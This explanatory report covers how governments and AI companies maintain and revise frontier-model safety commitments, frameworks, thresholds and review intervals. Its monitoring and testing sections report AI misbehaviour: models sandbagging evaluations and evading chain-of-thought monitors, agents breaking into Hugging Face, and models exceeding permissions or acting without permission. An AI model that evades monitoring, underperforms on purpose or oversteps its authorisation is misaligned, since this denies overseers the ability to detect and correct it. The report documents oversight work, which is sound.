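# Keeping AI safety controls current: how governments and companies maintain and revise their commitments

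## What has been promised, and by whom

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) release new models every few months, and a new model can often do things the previous one could not. Some of these abilities are dangerous if misused, such as finding weaknesses in computer networks or explaining how to make a chemical weapon. Since 2023 the leading companies have promised governments and the public that they will test for such abilities and guard against them. Most of these promises are voluntary or depend on an order that the next president can withdraw, so legislatures have mostly not settled when a company must review its safeguards or how far it may change them.

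The promises mainly concern *frontier models*, the models at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. That level keeps rising, and the commitments define it in different ways. Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, defines frontier systems as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)). A model can therefore leave the category when a rival overtakes it, even though it can still do as much harm as before. The White House's earlier *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) uses a fixed threshold. Where its commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more capable than any on the market in July 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, a level that many ordinary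 models now exceed.

President Trump's executive order 14409 of June 2026 has a narrower category, the *covered frontier model*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how skilled at cyber operations a model must be to qualify, and agencies measure that skill with a classified test (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

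A *safety control* is any measure meant to keep a model from causing harm, such as monitoring, limits on who may use the model, security around the files that contain it, and rules on when to stop developing it. Most people who use a chatbot have encountered one. For example, if someone asks which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed and how to make a lot of it, a second, smaller program flags the request and the user gets a refusal. How well such a filter works depends on how well its makers predicted what people would ask and what the model could do. If the next model can also browse the web and place orders, a filter built for typed questions and answers would leave much of what the model can do unchecked.

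Many companies set out their controls in a *safety framework*, a published document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which stronger controls are supposed to apply. Frameworks became common partly because of the Seoul summit, where 16 companies signed up to safety commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, signatories without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France.

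### What the promises rest on

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make or keep. Seven companies gave the Biden administration the first set in July 2023 (*Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*, a client alert by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 2023). The most recent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term he has ordered the executive branch to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

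Those who make such promises can also change them. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they publish the changes and the reasons. In *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), NDTV Profit found no penalties or enforcement mechanism in the accord between Trump and the tech leaders. Trump called it "morally binding", while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called it a statement of principles. A company that broke its word would presumably lose some public trust and might also bring legislation closer. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the signatories as saying that it may make sense over time to write the steps into law. The companies that made commitments in 2023 went further, saying that they intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. When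 eight more firms joined that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

An *executive arrangement* is an order, agreement or programme that a government's executive branch makes without new legislation. An executive order rests on the president's authority over federal agencies, and a later president can usually revoke it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) recounts that President Biden signed order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023 and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Order 14409 sets deadlines for agencies but only invites companies to take part, so a developer that does not share its new model does not violate the order. Under its terms, the order neither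 authorises compulsory licensing nor creates any right that a party could enforce in court against the government. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so companies considering the invitation know that the government can take stronger measures.

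Contracts should be firmer, since normally neither side can rewrite them alone and either can sue. The closest thing to a contract in this field is the pair of testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Each is a memorandum of understanding, which often records what the parties intend without giving either a legal remedy. The announcement, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes access to major new models before and after release but mentions no penalty for withholding it. It also presents the testing as building on the 2023 commitments and on Biden's executive order, which was revoked less than five months later.

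Only a statute can bind a company that does not want to take part, and only the legislature can change a statute. The European Union has such a statute, the AI Act, which is accompanied by a voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show they comply with the Act by adhering to the code, and that those who don't sign must prove compliance some other way. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. A company that left the code would lose this easier way to show compliance but would still have the same duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission's AI Office can enforce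 the rules for new models from August 2026 and for models already on the market from August 2027.

The United States has no federal equivalent, though several states have begun to legislate. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists state requirements for transparency plans, critical incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits.

### The arrangements in order of date

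The last entry below comes from a meeting between the accord's signatories and the Super Intelligence Force, the interagency group that Trump created in October 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

| Date | Arrangement | Who made the promise | In brief | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Test models, secure them, report on them | Crowell & Moring |
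| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework with thresholds | AGORA |
| 29 August 2024 | First US testing agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | Give a government institute access to new models | NIST |
| 10 July 2025 | EU code of practice | Companies that choose to sign | Follow a set method of complying with the AI Act | European Commission |
| 2 June 2026 | US executive order 14409 | The president, instructing agencies | Set up voluntary pre-release access for cyber testing | Federal Register |
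| 29 September 2026 | The accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | NDTV Profit |
| 3 December 2026 | First deadlines under the accord | The same six, with SpaceX in xAI's place | First steps due by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | CNA |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the 2023 American commitments, the Seoul commitments and the accord. Amazon and Microsoft signed the first two but not the accord. The original Seoul signatories also included Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined by February 2025. Of the accord's six signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole EU code and xAI signed one chapter, while Meta and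 Nvidia are not on the Commission's list. Two companies with equally capable models can therefore have made quite different commitments to different parties. The accord has fewer signatories than the 2023 commitments but is worded more broadly. Crowell & Moring point out that it purports to represent everyone "training and deploying frontier models", and far more companies deploy such models than train them.

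### The loop that keeps a control current

Whatever a promise is based on, the control behind it stays useful only if someone keeps repeating the same steps: measure the system, compare the result with a threshold, change the control, check that the change works, and report it. For the chatbot's filter, the company would first test how much a new model can explain about dangerous chemistry. It would then compare the score with the level at which its framework calls for stronger protection. If the score is above that level, the company might tighten the filter or restrict the model to customers it has vetted. Testers would then try to get past the new filter, because the change may do little in practice. Finally, the company would report its findings and changes to someone outside the team.

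Companies still do most of the testing of their own models. In *US AI accord*, Kumari describes developers running their own evaluations and *red-teaming* their models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Government bodies, including CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also test models by agreement with their developers. Under order 14409, a developer may also give the US government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

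The comparison depends on who sets the threshold. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The exception is the American cyber threshold, which the NSA director sets. Outsiders cannot easily follow that comparison because the benchmark is classified. The wider rules are also hard to see. The White House met the leading companies in early August 2026 to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. After the meeting, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration was withholding the rulebook from the public and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it.

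Decisions about changing a control are left almost entirely to the company. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, but the companies were free to ignore it. At the Seoul summit, companies promised that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but each company judges for itself how much risk remains.

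Checking is the least settled step. The accord assigns it first to a team inside the company and then to an external auditor or evaluator. Kumari observes that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. According to NDTV Profit, it is also unclear who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The December meeting settled only part of this. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, so the auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they stressed the importance of developing standards for the audits.

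Reports go to several audiences, and the public tends to get the least information. The 2023 signatories promised to publish a report on each significant new model within the scope of their commitments. The Seoul signatories also promised transparency, but they may withhold details from the public and share them with governments instead if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 testing agreements did not provide for public transparency about tests and results. The public therefore depends largely on a company's own account to learn whether it changed a control and whether the change worked.

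The central difficulty with these arrangements is that the promises themselves also need revising. A commitment that fixes a particular test, threshold or list of models goes out of date as the models improve, and a company can then comply fully while new dangers go unaddressed. If the company may revise the commitment freely, it can also weaken it, and the temptation will be greatest when keeping the promise would delay a valuable product. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a revision is justified. One company may raise a threshold because its old test was poor, and another because its new model failed the test, but both publish a new number and a reason for it. The Seoul commitments require companies to give their reasons but give nobody the power to reject them. The European approach puts the duties in a statute and leaves much of the method to a code. This prevents companies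 from changing the duties themselves, but the duties can then change only as fast as the legislature can amend the statute.

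## How quickly a safety control goes out of date

A safety control can go out of date when a model becomes more capable than the control's designers expected, when a test the control relies on becomes too easy, when the safeguard itself weakens, when a danger appears that no test covers, or when a legal definition no longer applies to the right models. Regular reviews catch some of these changes far better than others.

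The easiest change to catch is a model passing a threshold that a company has already set. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as the company's first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI decided on 7 August, almost four weeks before the release, that Astra might have reached this level, and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. A review with a fixed date might have missed the early evidence that prompted this change.

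In November, OpenAI also rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cyber. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, read the results as a moderate further gain in cyber skill and noted that OpenAI has no higher level to test for. Later models could therefore become much more dangerous without passing another cyber threshold.

### How much a model can improve between reviews

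How often a company should repeat its tests depends on how fast the abilities being tested grow. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and have the model attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and find the time at which that chance is 50%.

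The *doubling time* is how long the horizon takes to double. METR first estimated it at about seven months for the period since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that it may have shortened to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The latest estimate gives little sign of a slowdown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that horizons in METR's November update were doubling about every 3.6 months.

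UK AISI makes similar measurements for cyber tasks alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, and the institute could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

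If T is the time between reviews and d is the doubling time, the measured ability grows between one review and the next by a factor of

2^(T/d)

An ability that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, so a company that reviews a control annually will find that the ability has grown eightfold since the last review. The ability grows much less between reviews if they are more frequent, as the table shows.

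| Doubling time | Whose estimate | Growth between yearly reviews | Half-yearly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 17 times | 4.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update, relayed by Faisal | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | METR, possible rate in 2024 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 5.9 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
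| 7 months | METR, since 2019 | 3.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

The formula can also be used to find how often a company must review a control. To keep growth between reviews below a factor of k, the company must review the control at least every d × log₂(k), where d is the doubling time. To catch every doubling, it must review once per doubling time. To limit growth to 50%, it must review about every ten weeks if the doubling time is four months, every 52 days if it is 89 days, and every four months if it is seven months.

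Delays in acting on a review also matter. If a company reviews a filter every three months but needs another month to test and install a better one, the old filter stays in place for four months. If the ability doubles every four months, it will have doubled by the time the filter is replaced.

The company also has to estimate the doubling time, and may get it wrong. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that models' cyber ability was doubling every eight months, so a company that wanted to catch every doubling would have reviewed its cyber controls that often. At the rate the institute estimated three months later, the ability would more than triple between reviews.

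The doubling time could shrink further as AI models help to build their successors. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this effect. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Halving the doubling time squares the growth between reviews, so a fall from four months to two would turn an eightfold yearly increase into a 64-fold one. It is hard to know how far to rely on the researchers' finding, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Some of the speed-up may also already be part of the latest doubling times.

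Finally, the formula treats growth as smooth, whereas a company's best model improves in jumps. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Smooth growth with a four-month doubling time would have raised it by about 40%. Such jumps are a good reason to review controls whenever a new model is ready, and to use fixed dates as a backstop for changes between models, such as new ways to get past a filter.

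### Why longer tasks do not mean equally greater risk

An eightfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete may add a little danger or a lot, depending on the starting length. A model that goes from one-minute tasks to eight-minute tasks may still be unable to do anything harmful, while one that goes from one hour to a full working day might be able to carry out a break-in that previously needed a skilled person at every stage. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale can settle how big such steps are. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has a comparable unit for AI ability. "Exponential" progress therefore describes growth in what researchers measured, which may rise faster or more slowly than the ability they care about.

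METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every answer, the model never deals with other agents, and few tasks have limited resources or penalties for mistakes. Someone attacking a company's network would face defenders who respond, and one mistake could expose the attack. The recent acceleration may also be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

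OpenAI's internal figures suggest how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That would put their 50% horizon at a few hours at most, while METR's November update put the best models at about a working week. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do in practice and that the gap is growing. But the OpenAI agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, when it was 23%. A control designed around the March figure would have been out of date by October even if Naam is right about the chart.

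How much harm a model can do also depends on who has access to it and how well its targets defend themselves. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports UK AISI's warning that its data cannot show when models will reach particular thresholds or how they would perform against defended company systems. A company can use the formula to decide when a test result is too old to rely on, but it needs other evidence to judge how much the danger has grown.

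### When the tests become too easy

All this assumes that someone can still measure the ability, but tests also go out of date. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on it, and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra, released a little under two months later, scored 100%. This is called *saturation*, when the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. If the next model is twice as good at breaking into software, it will still score 100%, and a company that tied a control to that score would see no reason to change the control.

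Models have also improved quickly on UK AISI's tests of scientific knowledge. Specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. AISI found that frontier models have since far surpassed the experts in biology and are catching up quickly in chemistry. Knowing the answers is not enough for laboratory work, so AISI also tests whether models can write experimental protocols and work out why an experiment has failed.

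METR has too few long tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. METR (2026) noted in its progress report for February that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. In the newer set, only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The range of uncertainty around that model's estimated horizon of 12 hours ran from 5 hours to 66, as Lee points out. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, which amounts to almost 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR could hardly have used such a measurement to tell whether a control was slightly or badly out of date. It later arrived at three incompatible values for a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

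Longer tasks take a lot of work to produce because people must do them first. Having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of skilled work, and faster progress shortens the time before those tasks also become too easy. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks leave models plenty of room to improve, but people have to mark the test designs,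 so the results take longer and are more open to dispute.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is in a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Its own tests found slightly weaker results on some biological tasks, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects *sandbagging* (performing below one's real ability) because these results conflict, but differences between the tests could also explain the conflict. In either case, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classified US cyber benchmark has any of these problems.

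### When a safeguard weakens

A control can also fail because a new model makes it less effective. The best-documented case is the monitoring of *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. Companies run programs that check these steps for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a task. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

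The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

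These results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and saw no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text. So Astra may well misbehave less often than Sol, but people are less likely to notice when it does. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

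The way companies build models could make the problem worse. Astra reportedly uses *looped Transformers*, a design that passes information through the same parts of a model several times, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. In CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*, Pachocki acknowledges the wider problem that it gets harder to understand exactly what models can do as they become more capable.

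A company that checks only whether a model has passed a capability threshold would miss this decline in monitorability, because the safeguard can weaken at any level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

Limits on who may use a model can lose their value when other developers catch up. Suppose a company offers a model with strong cyber skills only to customers it has vetted. The restriction protects very little once another developer releases an equally skilled *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight models and the best closed ones for releases from January to September 2025. In later tests, which included GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it found a narrower gap in cyber ability. The company might therefore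 have less than half a year before it needs another protection.

### When a danger falls outside the tests

Reviewing safety controls more often does not help with a danger that nobody is measuring. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Testing only Sol's skill at cyber tasks would not have shown how often it exceeded its permissions.

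The improvement did not last into the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release partly because the model pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. A good result for one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor, even when the two appear weeks apart.

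Sometimes a company knows of a danger before it has a good way to measure it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it said it was still working on better benchmarks for conversations with people in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80% compared with the version of 15 August. People had therefore used a considerably less safe model for at least seven weeks.

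### When the law picks out the wrong models

Laws often identify powerful models by their *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. This is convenient because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. One common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that such thresholds go out of date fairly quickly and can become too loose or too strict.

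*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If they halved it every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need only a quarter as many in two years. It could then fall below the threshold while remaining just as dangerous, and the regulator would have to lower the threshold to include it. But cheaper computing also allows more developers to pass a fixed threshold, including some whose models are no longer unusual. If society has also become better at defending itself against those models, the regulator might raise the threshold to concentrate on more dangerous ones.

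A law can keep the compute threshold current by setting a fixed value and instructing a regulator to revise it, or by setting a rule that changes the value automatically. An automatic rule avoids delay, but lawmakers have to predict how quickly training methods will improve. A fixed value can take account of new evidence if the regulator acts on it. The EU's AI Act sets a fixed value and lets the Commission amend it without a new statute. California's law on frontier models instructs a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also recommends a review at least once a year, which is slow compared with the growth in the table above.

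An outdated legal definition can also affect a company's own policies. OpenAI's frontier governance framework uses the definitions in the Californian and European laws to decide which models it covers. If dangerous models start to fall outside those definitions, they will fall outside the framework too.

OpenAI has since proposed thresholds based on a more direct measure of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how capable models may become, which the industry could adjust as confidence in safety methods grows. The limits would be based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations. To pass the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria focused on monitorability.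 Unlike training compute, perplexity would reflect improvements from better training methods. But Pachocki concedes that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, which accounts for much of what recent models can do. OpenAI has published its own values, but they come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

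### Keeping the whole argument up to date

A *safety case* brings these checks together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

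For the chatbot in the previous section, the main claim might be that the public can use it without getting serious help making poison gas. The company could support this with two narrower claims, that the filter stops nearly all dangerous requests and that the answers that get through add little to what a library offers. Each claim needs evidence from tests. If the company later connects the chatbot to the web, the second claim may no longer hold, and anyone who has the written argument can see that this claim needs new evidence.

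A safety case can go out of date, especially if the company doesn't update it after writing it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and others, December 2024) proposes a way to prevent this, using methods borrowed from the makers of self-driving cars. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims in the safety case and keeps checking them after release. When an indicator passes a set limit, the developer has to reconsider that part of the safety case. For the chatbot, one indicator might be the share of testers' attacks that get past the filter. If the company had assumed that 1% would succeed and the figure rose to 5%, it would have to reconsider whether the public should still have access, without waiting for the next scheduled review. The method depends on choosing the right indicators, so it offers little protection against a danger that nobody has thought to measure.

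In September 2026 OpenAI set out how it would make a safety case for training a new model. This matters because a model can cause damage inside a company before it is released. Mowshowitz thought the plan would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but he was not sure it would be enough. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers. A model that does not advance therefore stays under the tighter restrictions of the earlier stage.

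OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders test some of its claims. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz lists the four claims Apollo will assess: training did not encourage such behaviour, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it. He welcomes the work but objects that the assessors have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

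The claim that a model's reasoning would reveal subversion may need the most frequent review. OpenAI's tests showed that monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra in September, and some showed that it fell further with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI for four months, longer than the time between those two releases.

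## How companies revise their own safety frameworks

Companies that publish safety frameworks also decide when to rewrite them, and the Seoul commitments of May 2024 left them almost complete control over how.

### What companies promised at Seoul

Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. In the text held by AGORA, companies also promise to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close their models are to the thresholds. This monitoring gives a company time to prepare, whereas a company that checks only whether a model has crossed a threshold may have to build new safeguards after the model is finished.

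The companies promised to keep improving how they assess risks, define thresholds and test safeguards, and to keep reviewing who inside the company is responsible for what. The commitments require them to publish and explain changes but set no review interval or notice period. A company could therefore comply even if it published a looser threshold on the same day it released a model that would have breached the old one.

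Governments have an advisory role, which can include evaluating a company's models. Signatories must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help judge whether the framework is adequate, so a company can comply by reporting that no outsiders do. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work together on shared thresholds for severe risks. These would give outsiders a standard for judging a company's revisions, but companies still set their own thresholds.

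Companies have treated their frameworks as drafts from the start. OpenAI (2025) called its framework a "living document" in a progress report for the Paris summit and published a substantially different version two months later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to update the policy periodically as a common feature of companies' frameworks. Companies' procedures for making these updates differ a good deal.

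### Who can change a framework

A *review trigger* is a date or event that requires someone to re-examine a control. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses a date, requiring the company to review the text at least once a year. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff considers proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

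An annual review can leave a framework's text unchanged. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows that on 27 October 2026 OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of its safety framework, more than 18 months later. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it grew about 24-fold in that time.

In August 2026, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI added that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, and it planned to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that a framework to codify the new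 practices was still in progress.

OpenAI has introduced important rules through blog posts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes compulsory monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activities it covers. That extra computing will make the rule tempting to relax, and until the rule is in its framework, OpenAI could relax it without publishing a revision.

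OpenAI has separate rules for revising its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Several senior staff, including the head of safety systems and the general counsel, can propose changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company formally assesses the framework at least once a year. The *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves practices that go beyond what the law requires to the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI can withdraw these more easily than the protections required by law.

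A framework also depends on the staff who apply it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

Anthropic gives its board a larger role. Under the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic also promised to publish each new version before it took effect, with a log of the differences. Since February 2026 the company has also published regular risk reports, which list changes to the policy since the last report.

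Google DeepMind has committed to reviewing its safety framework periodically but has not set fixed dates. It revised the framework in February 2025 and again that September. Meta and xAI said in their 2025 frameworks that they expected to publish updates.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 |
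| Review trigger | Risk reports every three to six months | A review at least once a year | Periodic review |
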